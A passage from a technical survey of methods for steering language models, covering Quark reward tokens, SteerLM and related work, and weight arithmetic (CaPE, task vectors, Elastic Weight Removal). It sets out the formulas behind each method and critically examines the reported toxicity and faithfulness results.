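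The model may still respond correctly to $r_5$ on prompts that never reached the top quantile, since what it learns about the token from other prompts can generalize. Some generalization must happen anyway, because test prompts are always new. Lu and colleagues did not test whether it is weaker for these prompts, and such a weakness could go unnoticed in their averages. Their main toxicity test used only harmless prompts, where the problem should be smallest.

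Ranking the replies to each prompt separately would guarantee every prompt a top-quantile example. The café reply that scored 0.60 would then get $r_5$, and the token would mean "the best reply the model wrote to this prompt", even when that reply is partly invented. Separate ranking also needs several replies per prompt, and Quark, as Lu and colleagues describe it, samples one per prompt in each round.

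### Toxicity, sentiment and repetition

Lu and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment that Liu and colleagues designed for DExperts. They trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts from a collection that tends to provoke toxic text, with *K* = 5 and Perspective API as the reward. They generated 25 continuations for each of the same 10,000 harmless test prompts. The average maximum toxicity in the table is the score of the most toxic of the 25, averaged over all prompts. The last column gives the same measure for prompts from a story-writing dataset not used in training.

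| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Average maximum toxicity, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.572 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.03 | 0.261 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.343 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.234 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.193 |

Quark has the lowest toxicity in every column and the lowest perplexity of the steered models. Its lead over DExperts is less certain than it looks, because Perspective API supplied both the test scores and the reward used to train Quark and PPO. DExperts was trained on human-labelled comments, without those scores.

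The other reason is that the perplexities, 12.47 for Quark and 32.41 for DExperts, are not comparable. Lu and colleagues took the DExperts figure from Liu and colleagues. For unsteered GPT-2 Large, Lu's group measured 11.31 and Liu's group measured 25.5, so the two groups must have calculated perplexity differently. Relative to each group's own baseline, DExperts raised perplexity by 27% and Quark by 10%. PPO, which Lu and colleagues ran themselves, raised it by 26%.

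Human raters found much smaller differences. Three raters compared each pair of continuations, for 100 prompts. They picked Quark as less toxic than plain GPT-2 in 21% of comparisons and GPT-2 as less toxic in 7%; the rest were presumably ties. The result was 14% to 10% against DExperts and 12% to 12% against PPO, although Lu and colleagues write that raters preferred Quark to every baseline. Quark did win on story prompts, by 15% to 8% over PPO and 16% to 7% over DExperts. Even so, the ratings give little support for ranking Quark above PPO, and the automatic scores come from single training runs without error bars.

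The sentiment reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive a text is, and the same classifier again scored the test. On neutral prompts, 95.0% of Quark's continuations were positive, about the same as for DExperts (94.5%) and PPO (94.1%). On prompts that plain GPT-2 had always continued negatively, the shares were 46.6% for Quark, 43.1% for PPO and 36.4% for DExperts. Human raters agreed with the classifier here, and found Quark's text more positive than DExperts' in 32% of comparisons and less positive in 18%. The large gap between neutral and negative prompts may arise because difficult prompts seldom reach the top quantile, but the ranking need not be the cause, since DExperts has no quantiles and shows an even larger gap.

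Reducing repetition was the one task where a simpler method did better than Quark. Lu and colleagues rewarded a smaller GPT-2 for varied wording in continuations of Wikipedia text. On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters gave the continuations 1.96 overall before Quark and 2.77 after it. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, scored 3.00. Combining the two methods scored 3.87, close to the 4.07 that raters gave the real Wikipedia text.

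Training took about 100 GPU hours for toxicity or sentiment, roughly six times as many as for the large DExperts pair, and about 600 for repetition.

### What each part contributes

Lu and colleagues also trained versions of the toxicity model with parts removed or changed, and tested them on held-out prompts. Variety in the table is the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

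| Source of new samples | Quantiles used in training | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under the top token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.83 |
| Model under random tokens | All | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.84 |
| Original model only | All | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.80 |
| Model under the top token | Top only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| Model without any tokens | Top only | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.77 |

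The third row is close to ordinary control-token training, since the labelled text never improves. It accounts for about 70% of Quark's reduction in toxicity, assuming unsteered GPT-2 scores about the same on these prompts as on the test prompts. Sampling under the top token adds the rest. That gain comes from searching where the rewards are high, since sampling under random tokens adds almost nothing.

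Training on the top quantile alone lowers toxicity further but damages the text. With limited data, the low quantiles evidently affect what the model writes under $r_K$, although the formula from Bayes' rule implies that they should not. Lu and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on the best samples overfits them, and the other four-fifths of the pool seem to prevent this by keeping ordinary text in the training data. The last row is harder to explain. One of the last two versions is more than twice as toxic as the other, though they should behave much alike. A model that trains only on the top quantile has the same token in front of every prompt, so the token carries no information.

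The KL penalty in the objective has only a small effect. Removing it raised perplexity from 12.72 to 13.29 and lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 3.5% to 3.1%. Replacing the exact divergence with the estimate commonly used in PPO made both figures worse than having no penalty (13.86 and 3.8%). A larger penalty coefficient β lowered perplexity and slightly increased toxicity.

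Increasing the number of quantiles, *K*, reduced toxicity but made the text slightly less fluent, because the top quantile became a smaller and better share of the pool. More frequent sampling also reduced toxicity.

### Training on rewards and attributes after Quark

Later researchers applied such labels earlier in training and to more attributes. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues labelled the pretraining text. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 3.32 billion tokens, with a "good" or "bad" token before every sentence, depending on a classifier's score. The average toxicity score of the model's output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with the "good" token. Here, too, the same classifier labelled the training data and graded the output. Adding the tokens only in a later phase of training worked much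 less well.

Korbak and colleagues compared this with four alternatives, including discarding low-scoring documents, and found that the tokens best balanced wanted behaviour and ability overall. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) lists two exceptions. Unlikelihood training held up better against prompts designed to provoke toxic text, and discarding low-scoring documents gave better results on a programming test.

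*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single reward with several ratings that users can set. It started from conversations that volunteers had rated for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. It converted seven of these ratings to a scale from 0 to 9 and trained one model to predict them, so that the model could label other datasets. A second model, with 43 billion weights, learned to write responses given a prompt and a line of ratings. The second model then generated responses with quality set to 9, the first model rated them, and the second trained on the rated responses. This step resembles one round of Quark.

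Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their models' responses with those of ChatGPT 3.5 on 80 prompts. A model with ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's score. Adding the human ratings to the input raised this to 96.2%, and the finished SteerLM reached 104.2%. The round of training on self-generated samples contributed only half a point, whereas renewed sampling accounted for a substantial part of the effect in Quark. Quark repeated the step sixteen times and started from a model that had never seen labelled data. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, and SteerLM's were 60% longer than ChatGPT's. Twelve human raters also preferred SteerLM, but the margins of error overlapped.

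*HelpSteer* (2023) applied SteerLM to Meta's open 70-billion-weight model, Llama 2, using ratings from 0 to 4. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), which uses written comments instead of numbers, a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and its perplexity became very large. That version used different data and training stages from the original, so SteerLM itself may not be the cause.

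By 2026 reward tokens had also become a tool for reinforcement learning. Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, trained models to complete tasks by calling software tools over several turns. The usual algorithm, GRPO, makes several attempts at each task and compares them with each other. An attempt *j* with reward $R_j$ gets the value

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that task, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The model learns in proportion to $A_j$. If all attempts fail, or all succeed, every $A_j$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Comparing within a prompt thus has a weakness of its own. Quark would still train on such samples, since it ranks them against the rest of the pool.

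Zhong and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, marked with a high-reward or a low-reward token. During reinforcement learning, they randomly assigned one of the two tokens to each of five attempts per task. If the model succeeds 90% of the time under one token and 10% under the other, their formula guarantees an average reward variance of at least 0.128 within a group, so most groups give the model something to learn from. On a tool-use benchmark, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed 85% of the tasks when trained with random tokens during reinforcement learning and 73.75% when trained without them. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed 48.75% and 46.25%. The benchmark had only 80 tasks, so the differences were nine tasks for Qwen and two for Llama. Without the initial fine-tuning, the tokens improved neither model, as one would expect, because they had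 no meaning yet.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) again added labels during pretraining, but used 844 instead of two. They derived the labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. For each stretch of about 256 tokens, a label can mark a feature as present or absent, or leave it open. Ordinary models infer from the text so far what kind of text should follow, so anyone who writes part of the text can steer the model away from what was intended. *Steerable by Design* addresses this weakness by processing the labels in a separate part of the model, where the text cannot alter them.

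Castillo and colleagues report that the resulting model, which has 3 billion weights, resisted hostile prompts much better than Qwen2.5-3B and was about as steerable, despite being trained on less than 5% as much data. However, the approach requires a new architecture and training from scratch, so it cannot steer an existing model.

### Asking for an intermediate level

There is little evidence that users can get a chosen intermediate level of toxicity by requesting a 5 on the scale from 0 to 9. Lu and colleagues report that toxicity fell steadily from the worst quantile to the best at every stage of training, and that the requested quantile correlated strongly with the reward. But toxicity also fell within every quantile as training went on. The middle token therefore marks a middle rank in a pool that keeps improving, and users can't know in advance how toxic its output will be.

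SteerLM's ratings have a fixed meaning, which makes it a better test. Dong and colleagues set the toxicity rating to four different levels and measured the responses to 100 provocative prompts with Perspective API:

| Requested toxicity | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The averages are in the right order, but more than half of the increase comes between 0 and 3, and the later steps are small enough to be noise. Even at 9, the average stays near the bottom of Perspective's 0-to-1 scale. For humour, Dong and colleagues show only two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one at level 9 but said it knew none at level 6 or below. When asked how to spend a day, its humour increased gradually, from a plain list at low levels to a list with a quip at 6 and a flirtatious one-liner at 9.

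A likely cause, according to *HelpSteer2* (2024), is that SteerLM's training does not explicitly make responses match the requested ratings. The model learns to reproduce responses that had certain ratings, but it is never penalised for answering a request for a 6 with a response that would be rated 3. The revised method, SteerLM 2.0, derives a target from Bayes' rule, using a reward model that estimates how likely a response is to have the requested ratings. It then samples several responses to each prompt and trains the model to bring its probabilities closer to that target.

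## Adding and subtracting weight differences, 2021 to 2023

Fine-tuning a copy of a model changes its weights, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives one difference per weight. Between 2021 and 2023, three groups of researchers steered models by adding such differences to a model's weights or subtracting them. Like DExperts, this method requires training an expert, an anti-expert or both, but it combines the weights once, before anyone uses the model.

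To see how the three methods differ, suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 in an anti-expert fine-tuned on hallucinated text, and 0.45 in an expert fine-tuned on faithful text. Real models have hundreds of millions of weights, and each method applies its formula to every weight separately.

### CaPE: adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert

The oldest of the three methods, Contrastive Parameter Ensembling (CaPE), comes from work on news summaries ("parameter" is another word for weight). Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) point out in *CaPE* that many of the human-written summaries used for training contain claims that the article does not support, and that a model trained on them learns to add such claims.

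The simplest remedy is to delete the bad examples. Choubey and colleagues tried this on XSUM, a dataset of short news summaries, and kept about 50,000 of 204,000 training examples. The deleted examples had evidently been useful too, because the model trained without them mentioned 42.6% of the names in the human summaries, compared with 53.7% for a model trained on everything. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the human one, also fell from 45.7 to 41.7.

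CaPE uses both the good and the bad examples:

1. Train a summarizer on all the data.
2. Score every training summary against its article with an automatic measure, and pick out a clean subset and a noisy subset.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the summarizer on the clean subset, which gives the expert, and another on the noisy subset, which gives the anti-expert.
4. Add the scaled difference between the two to the summarizer's weights:

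$$\theta_{\text{CaPE}} = \theta_B + \alpha\,(\theta_E - \theta_{AE})$$

Here $\theta_B$, $\theta_E$ and $\theta_{AE}$ are the weights of the base summarizer, the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the steering factor. With α = 0.5, the invented weight becomes 0.50 + 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.70) = 0.375. DExperts applies a formula of the same form to logits, but repeats the calculation for every token.

Choubey and colleagues picked the subsets with two measures. Entity precision is the share of words in a summary's names that also occur in the article. It catches invented names but misses a real person credited with someone else's actions. Dependency arc entailment (DAE) can catch such errors. It splits the summary into pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject, and uses a classifier to judge whether the article supports each link. A summary counted as clean if its entity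 precision was 100% or, under DAE, if it had no unsupported links. A summary apparently counted as noisy if its entity precision was below 75% or, under DAE, if it had more than ten unsupported links, though the paper's appendix lists these two values in the reverse order. The expert and the anti-expert can use different measures, so CaPE has four versions.

Both copies start from the finished summarizer. This matters because, according to earlier research that Choubey and colleagues cite, averaging the weights of networks with different starting points may produce something no better than random weights. They also tried training the expert and the anti-expert from plain BART, the general language model behind their summarizer. Entity precision improved by about as much, but DAE scores and ROUGE were worse, and the gap widened as α increased. They attribute the worse scores to the subsets,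 which were large enough to adjust a summarizer but too small to train a good one. Starting from the finished summarizer was also quicker, because it took only one pass through each subset.

### What CaPE did for summaries

A larger α makes the summaries more faithful but eventually lowers ROUGE and coverage of the article's content. Choubey and colleagues therefore tested values in steps of 0.2 and allowed a loss of at most 1% in both ROUGE-1 and entity recall on held-out data. Entity recall is the share of names in the human summary that the model also mentions. The table shows the version they considered the best compromise, which used DAE to select the expert's data and entity precision to select the anti-expert's. The second dataset, CNN/DM, has longer summaries that stay closer to the article's wording.

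| Dataset and model | Summaries with no unsupported links | Entity precision | Entity recall | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, base | 34.8% | 63.8% | 53.7% | 45.34 |
| XSUM, expert alone | 41.4% | 67.7% | 53.0% | 44.79 |
| XSUM, CaPE | 40.6% | 68.2% | 53.9% | 45.14 |
| XSUM, CaPE with α = 1 | 48.8% | 74.3% | 52.3% | 43.56 |
| CNN/DM, base | 75.0% | 98.4% | 58.9% | 44.05 |
| CNN/DM, expert alone | 80.4% | 98.3% | 60.4% | 44.04 |
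| CNN/DM, CaPE | 83.0% | 98.9% | 58.9% | 43.71 |

On XSUM, the expert alone did about as well as CaPE within the 1% limit, so the anti-expert added little there. CaPE also has an adjustable α. At α = 1, nearly half of the summaries had no unsupported links, more than with the expert alone, but ROUGE fell by almost two points. On CNN/DM, CaPE was better than the expert even at the cautious setting, and a version that used DAE for both subsets reached 86.8%. The paper's headline improvements of 16.69% on XSUM and 15.78% on CNN/DM are relative to the base model's score and correspond to 5.8 and 11.8 percentage points.

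Averaging weights does not help by itself. When Choubey and colleagues averaged the base model with two copies fine-tuned on random subsets, the share of summaries with no unsupported links fell to 33.5% on XSUM and 67.4% on CNN/DM. They also tested the expert and the anti-expert separately, using the base model in place of the other in the formula. Each improved faithfulness, but using both improved it faster as α grew. This is partly to be expected, since the expert and anti-expert usually differ more from each other than either does from the base model, so the same α changes the weights more.

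The measures in the table were also used to select the training data, so they may overstate CaPE's gains. QAFactEval, which like Q² is based on questions and answers, was not used in the selection. CaPE's QAFactEval score was 4.8% higher than the base model's on XSUM and 1.1% higher on CNN/DM. Human raters also compared summaries of 100 articles from each dataset. On XSUM, they found CaPE's summary more consistent with the article in 19% of cases and less consistent in 14%. On CNN/DM, the figures were 6% and 2%. All of these results favour CaPE, but the differences in the human ratings could be due to chance because the raters saw so few articles.

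CaPE also changed the length of the summaries. In XSUM, the noisy summaries that DAE selected averaged 23.5 words and the clean ones 20.2, and the steered summaries became shorter as α increased. In CNN/DM, the clean summaries were longer than the noisy ones, and the steered summaries became longer. The subtraction cancels what the two subsets have in common but keeps any systematic difference between them, including unintended ones such as length.

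The extra fine-tuning added 6 to 14% to the training time but did not slow generation. Methods that used another model to correct finished summaries doubled the generation time.

### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated the weight difference as an object in its own right and called it a task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

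The weights before fine-tuning are $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, and the weights after it are $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. To steer a model, one adds a scaled task vector to its weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

With λ = 1, adding the vector to the original model gives the fine-tuned model, and with λ = 0.5 it gives a model halfway between the two. A negative λ moves the original model in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. For the invented weight, the anti-expert's task vector is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and subtracting half of it from the original 0.50 gives 0.40. CaPE gave 0.375 because it also added half of the expert's difference of −0.05.

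Ilharco and colleagues tested this kind of subtraction on toxic language. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with a toxicity rating above 0.8 to make it write toxic text, then subtracted the task vector from the original model. They scored 1,000 texts from each model with the Detoxify classifier. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles to check whether the model's general ability had suffered.

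| Model | Texts classified as toxic | Average toxicity score | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10 billion |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |

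Subtracting the task vector reduced the number of toxic texts from 48 to 8 and raised perplexity by only 0.5. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did slightly worse on both measures. A random vector as large as the task vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Gradient ascent trains the model to make toxic comments less probable and has no natural stopping point. Here it destroyed the model, which assigned almost no probability to ordinary text. None of its output counted as toxic, but the average toxicity score was high, presumably because the output was gibberish that the classifier could not classify.

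These figures are not comparable with those for DExperts. Perplexity here measures how well the steered model predicts human-written text, so a model could score well and still write dull replies. The 4.8% is a share of individual texts, while the DExperts figures measure how many prompts had at least one toxic continuation.

Subtraction also worked on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, and subtracted each task vector in turn. In the largest version of CLIP, average accuracy on the subtracted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size reduced ImageNet accuracy to the same 72.9%, so this loss may result simply from changing the weights by that amount.

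Adding task vectors can give one model several abilities. With two of the image tasks, the combined model kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of separate fine-tuned models, and with all eight it kept 91.2%. For text, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned versions of T5 on four language tests, then tried adding each of 427 task vectors from models that other people had published. The best vector for each test, chosen on held-out data, raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6, a small gain for so many candidates, though it required no further training.

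Task vectors can also form analogies. If task A relates to task B as C relates to D, then

$$\tau_D \approx \tau_C + (\tau_B - \tau_A)$$

Suppose someone wants to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews but has labels only for Amazon reviews. They can start with the task vector for Amazon sentiment, add the vector from training on the plain text of Yelp reviews, and subtract the vector from training on the plain text of Amazon reviews. For the smallest T5, the unchanged Amazon classifier was 88.6% accurate on Yelp reviews, and this method raised accuracy to 89.9%. Training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 91.1%. For the largest T5, the method improved accuracy by only 0.1 points.

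### CaPE as a special case

CaPE appeared before task arithmetic but is a special case of it, as Daheim and colleagues show. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting point, and let the expert and the anti-expert have the task vectors $\tau_E = \theta_E - \theta_0$ and $\tau_{AE} = \theta_{AE} - \theta_0$. Adding one and subtracting the other with the same factor gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\theta' &= \theta_0 + \lambda\tau_E - \lambda\tau_{AE} \\
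&= \theta_0 + \lambda(\theta_E - \theta_0) - \lambda(\theta_{AE} - \theta_0) \\
&= \theta_0 + \lambda(\theta_E - \theta_{AE})
\end{aligned}
$$

The two copies of $\lambda\theta_0$ cancel, and the last line is the CaPE formula. For the invented weight, 0.50 + 0.5 × (−0.05) − 0.5 × 0.20 is again 0.375. CaPE uses the same factor $\lambda$ for both vectors, while task arithmetic allows a separate factor for each, so a user could subtract the anti-expert strongly and add the expert only weakly.

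*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a later paper, also uses the contrast between two opposite copies of a model, in a method called *contrastive weight steering*. The model first generates the training data itself under two system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), one asking for a trait and the other for its opposite. The researchers then remove these prompts, fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of responses, and subtract one copy's weights from the other's. They can apply the difference to the original model or to other models fine-tuned from it.

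Task arithmetic and CaPE multiply every weight's difference by the same factor. Daheim and colleagues doubted that all weights are equally responsible for hallucination. They pointed to studies of machine translation in which hallucinations coincided with unusual patterns of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each input token affects the output. This correlation doesn't prove that a few weights cause the problem, but it suggests that some weights matter more than others. If so, using the same factor for all of them damages some weights needlessly and changes others too little.

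### How Fisher information measures importance

Fisher information measures how much a small change in a weight changes the model's output distribution. The link to the KL divergence takes a few steps. Let *p* be the probabilities that a model with weights θ gives to possible replies *y*, and change the weights by a small amount δ. The divergence is an average over the replies that the original model would write:

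$$D_{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\delta}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(y) - \log p_{\theta+\delta}(y)\big]$$

For small δ, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the last term:

$$\log p_{\theta+\delta}(y) \approx \log p_\theta(y) + \delta^\top g(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H(y)\,\delta$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. The average of *g* is zero. Since *g* equals ∇*p*/*p*, multiplying each reply's *g* by its probability *p* and adding the results gives the sum of ∇*p* over all replies. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

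The matrix *H* equals ∇²*p*/*p* − *gg*ᵀ. The first part averages to zero for the same reason, so the average of *H* is minus the average of *gg*ᵀ. Substituting both results gives

$$D_{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[g(y)\,g(y)^\top\big]$$

*F* is the Fisher information matrix. It has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 250 million weights would need about 6 × 10¹⁶ entries. In practice, researchers usually keep only the diagonal, which has one number $f_i$ per weight and ignores how weights act together:

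$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i f_i\,\delta_i^2$$

Changing a weight by 0.1 therefore adds about 0.045 to the divergence if its Fisher value is 9, but only 0.005 if the value is 1.

A model with a single weight can be used to check the formula. The weight is the difference between the logits of two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so its Fisher value is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. To make both probabilities 0.5, the weight has to change by 0.847, and the formula gives a divergence of ½ × 0.21 × 0.847² ≈ 0.075. The exact value, calculated in the first section, is 0.082.

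Daheim and colleagues estimated the diagonal from a dataset *D*:

$$f = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{reply} \mid \text{dialogue}, \text{document})\big)^2$$

For each example, the program calculates the slope of the reply's log-probability with respect to each weight and squares it, then averages the squares over all the examples. This takes less computation than the exact calculation but departs from the derivation, because the replies come from the dataset instead of the model. In the two-token model, if every example in the data had the first token, the estimate would be 0.3² = 0.09 instead of 0.21. The estimate therefore depends on how well the model fits the data as well as on each weight's importance. The derivation also assumes small changes, but steering may change the weights considerably. It is safest to treat these values as a rough guide to importance.

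### Elastic Weight Removal

Elastic Weight Removal (EWR) starts with a language model that has been fine-tuned on dialogues, with weights $\theta_0$. An anti-expert fine-tuned from it on hallucinated replies supplies the task vector $\tau_1 = \theta_{AE} - \theta_0$. The program estimates one set of Fisher values, $f_0$, on the full dialogue data and another, $f_1$, on the anti-expert's data. It then calculates for each weight

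$$\theta' = \frac{\lambda_0 f_0\,\theta_0 - \lambda_1 f_1\,\tau_1}{\lambda_0 f_0 + \lambda_1 f_1}$$

The factors $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ are single numbers that set the overall balance, while the Fisher values vary from weight to weight. The denominator keeps the result on the right scale, because Fisher values can be many times smaller than the weights.

If the invented weight has a Fisher value of 9 for the base model and 1 for the task vector, it matters mainly for ordinary dialogue. With both factors at 1, the formula gives (9 × 0.50 − 1 × 0.20) ÷ 10 = 0.43, a smaller change than with task arithmetic. If the Fisher values are reversed, the weight matters mainly for hallucination, and the result is (1 × 0.50 − 9 × 0.20) ÷ 10 = −0.13.

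That second result is surprising. The anti-expert's training moved the weight up by only 0.20, yet EWR moves it down by 0.63. The reason is that the formula also shrinks the original weight. Let *w* be the task vector's share of the denominator:

$$w = \frac{\lambda_1 f_1}{\lambda_0 f_0 + \lambda_1 f_1}, \qquad \theta' = (1-w)\,\theta_0 - w\,\tau_1 = \theta_0 - w\,\theta_{AE}$$

The factor 1 − *w* pulls $\theta_0$ towards zero before the task vector has any effect. The last expression follows because $\theta_0 + \tau_1$ is the anti-expert's weight. EWR therefore subtracts a share of the anti-expert's whole weight, whereas task arithmetic subtracts only a share of the change. This table separates the two effects for the invented weight:

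| Fisher value, base | Fisher value, task vector | Share *w* | Reduction from shrinking | Reduction from task vector | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.18 | −0.13 |

In every row, shrinking accounts for more of the change than the task vector does. Shrinking also changes weights that the anti-expert's training did not. If the anti-expert's weight were still 0.50, the task vector would be zero and task arithmetic would change nothing, but EWR would reduce the weight to 0.45 in the first row and to 0.05 in the last. Subtracting only $w\tau_1$ would avoid this shrinking and, for the original example, give 0.48 and 0.32 in those rows.

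The shrinking probably comes from the way Daheim and colleagues adapted an existing method. Fisher-weighted averaging merges whole models and, for each weight, gives more influence to the model in which that weight is more important. A weight of 0.50 in both models stays at 0.50, whatever the Fisher values are. EWR replaces one of the models with a negative task vector, whose entries are usually close to zero, so the average moves towards zero too. The size of this effect depends on *w*, which was presumably small for most of the weights that dialogue depends on, since the resulting models still wrote coherent dialogue. Daheim and colleagues describe the two sets of Fisher values as competing over how far each weight changes, and do not discuss the shrinking. *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* later examined the assumptions behind averaging, task arithmetic and Fisher-weighted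 merging, and linked the errors of weighted averaging to mismatches between the models' gradients.

The preprint defines the denominator inconsistently. Its general formula uses a negative $\lambda_i$ for behaviour to remove, and this $\lambda_i$ also appears in the denominator, where it would subtract the anti-expert's Fisher value. With Fisher values of 9 and 1, this would turn 0.50 into 4.3 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.54, closer to the anti-expert. With equal Fisher values, the denominator would be zero. The expanded form for a single anti-expert keeps the factors positive and adds the Fisher terms, and the calculations here follow that form. The printed algorithm also adds them, but multiplies the last one by a task vector, which looks like a misprint.

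The algorithm's notation for $f_1$ also treats the task vector as a model that assigns probabilities to replies. Daheim and colleagues note that a task vector, being a list of weight differences, usually can't produce meaningful text, so the program probably calculates these gradients with the anti-expert's full weights.

### Training the anti-expert on hallucinated replies

Training the anti-expert requires examples of hallucination. For Wizard of Wikipedia, Daheim and colleagues could use labels from FaithDial, whose annotators had marked replies containing opinions or other information not found in the document. The customer-service data had no such labels, so they tried several ways to generate hallucinated examples automatically.

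Surprisingly, swapping the document worked about as well as using the human labels. The program keeps the conversation and the human reply but replaces the document with one from a randomly chosen example. In the ferry case, the traveller still asks about taking her bike over on Sunday, and the reply is still "There is no Sunday ferry, but on another day your bike would travel free." But the document now lists a hotel's breakfast hours. The reply was faithful to the timetable, but it is a hallucination given the new document. A model trained on thousands of such examples learns to write plausible replies that its document doesn't support.

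This needs no data beyond the dialogue dataset, and it keeps the replies well written, so the anti-expert should differ from the base model mainly in how it uses the document. But it teaches an extreme form of hallucination. Real errors are often closer to the source, such as a dropped "not" or a wrong date, and a model that has learned to ignore the document may not have learned to make them. Subtracting its task vector should make the steered model rely more on the document, but may not remove these subtler mistakes.

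Daheim and colleagues fine-tuned the base dialogue model for up to ten passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out examples. They trained the anti-expert and the experts for only five passes to keep them close to their starting point. They trained the faithfulness expert, which CaPE and DExperts also need, on the replies that had received the "entailed" token in the control-token data.

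### Training the abstractiveness expert

Subtracting the hallucination anti-expert tended to make the model copy more from the document. To counteract this, Daheim and colleagues trained a second expert on replies that rephrase the document, which gives another task vector $\tau_2$ with its own Fisher values $f_2$. The full formula is

$$\theta' = \frac{\lambda_0 f_0\,\theta_0 - \lambda_1 f_1\,\tau_1 + \lambda_2 f_2\,\tau_2}{\lambda_0 f_0 + \lambda_1 f_1 + \lambda_2 f_2}$$

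The user can adjust $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ separately, without further training. But each additional task vector adds a term to the denominator, which shrinks the original weight further. With all factors at 1 and Fisher values of 9, 1 and 1, the original weight shrinks to 9/11 of its size, compared with 9/10 for a single task vector.

The program selects training replies that use the document's words without copying long stretches of it. It sorts all examples by density, the measure of copied spans described in the first section, divides them into three equal groups, and keeps the group with the lowest density. A reply can have low density because it is unrelated to the document, so the program then keeps only replies with high coverage, meaning that many of their words also occur in the document.

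The coverage rule excludes some of the best examples. The faithful, rephrased ferry reply shares few words with the document, so the program would probably reject it. The expert therefore learns to rearrange the document's words more than to find new ones. It also trains on less than a third of the data, which Daheim and colleagues acknowledge could hurt the model.

The follow-up questions in DSTC9's human replies cause a further problem because they lower a reply's density by making it longer without copying anything from the document. Suppose an employee's whole reply is eight consecutive words copied from an FAQ entry, which gives a density of 8² ÷ 8 = 8. If she adds an eight-word question that shares no words with the document, the density falls to 8² ÷ 16 = 4, though the answer is still a copy. An expert trained on replies selected for low density may therefore learn to ask longer questions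 instead of rephrasing the answer.

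## Five methods compared on document-grounded dialogue, 2023

The studies described so far used different models, data and measures, so their scores can't show which method works best. Daheim and colleagues applied five methods to the same two Flan-T5 models and the same dialogues, and always supplied the correct document. They tested control tokens, Quark, DExperts, noisy-channel reranking and three versions of weight arithmetic (task arithmetic, CaPE and Elastic Weight Removal, or EWR). EWR was their own method, so they had a stake in the result.

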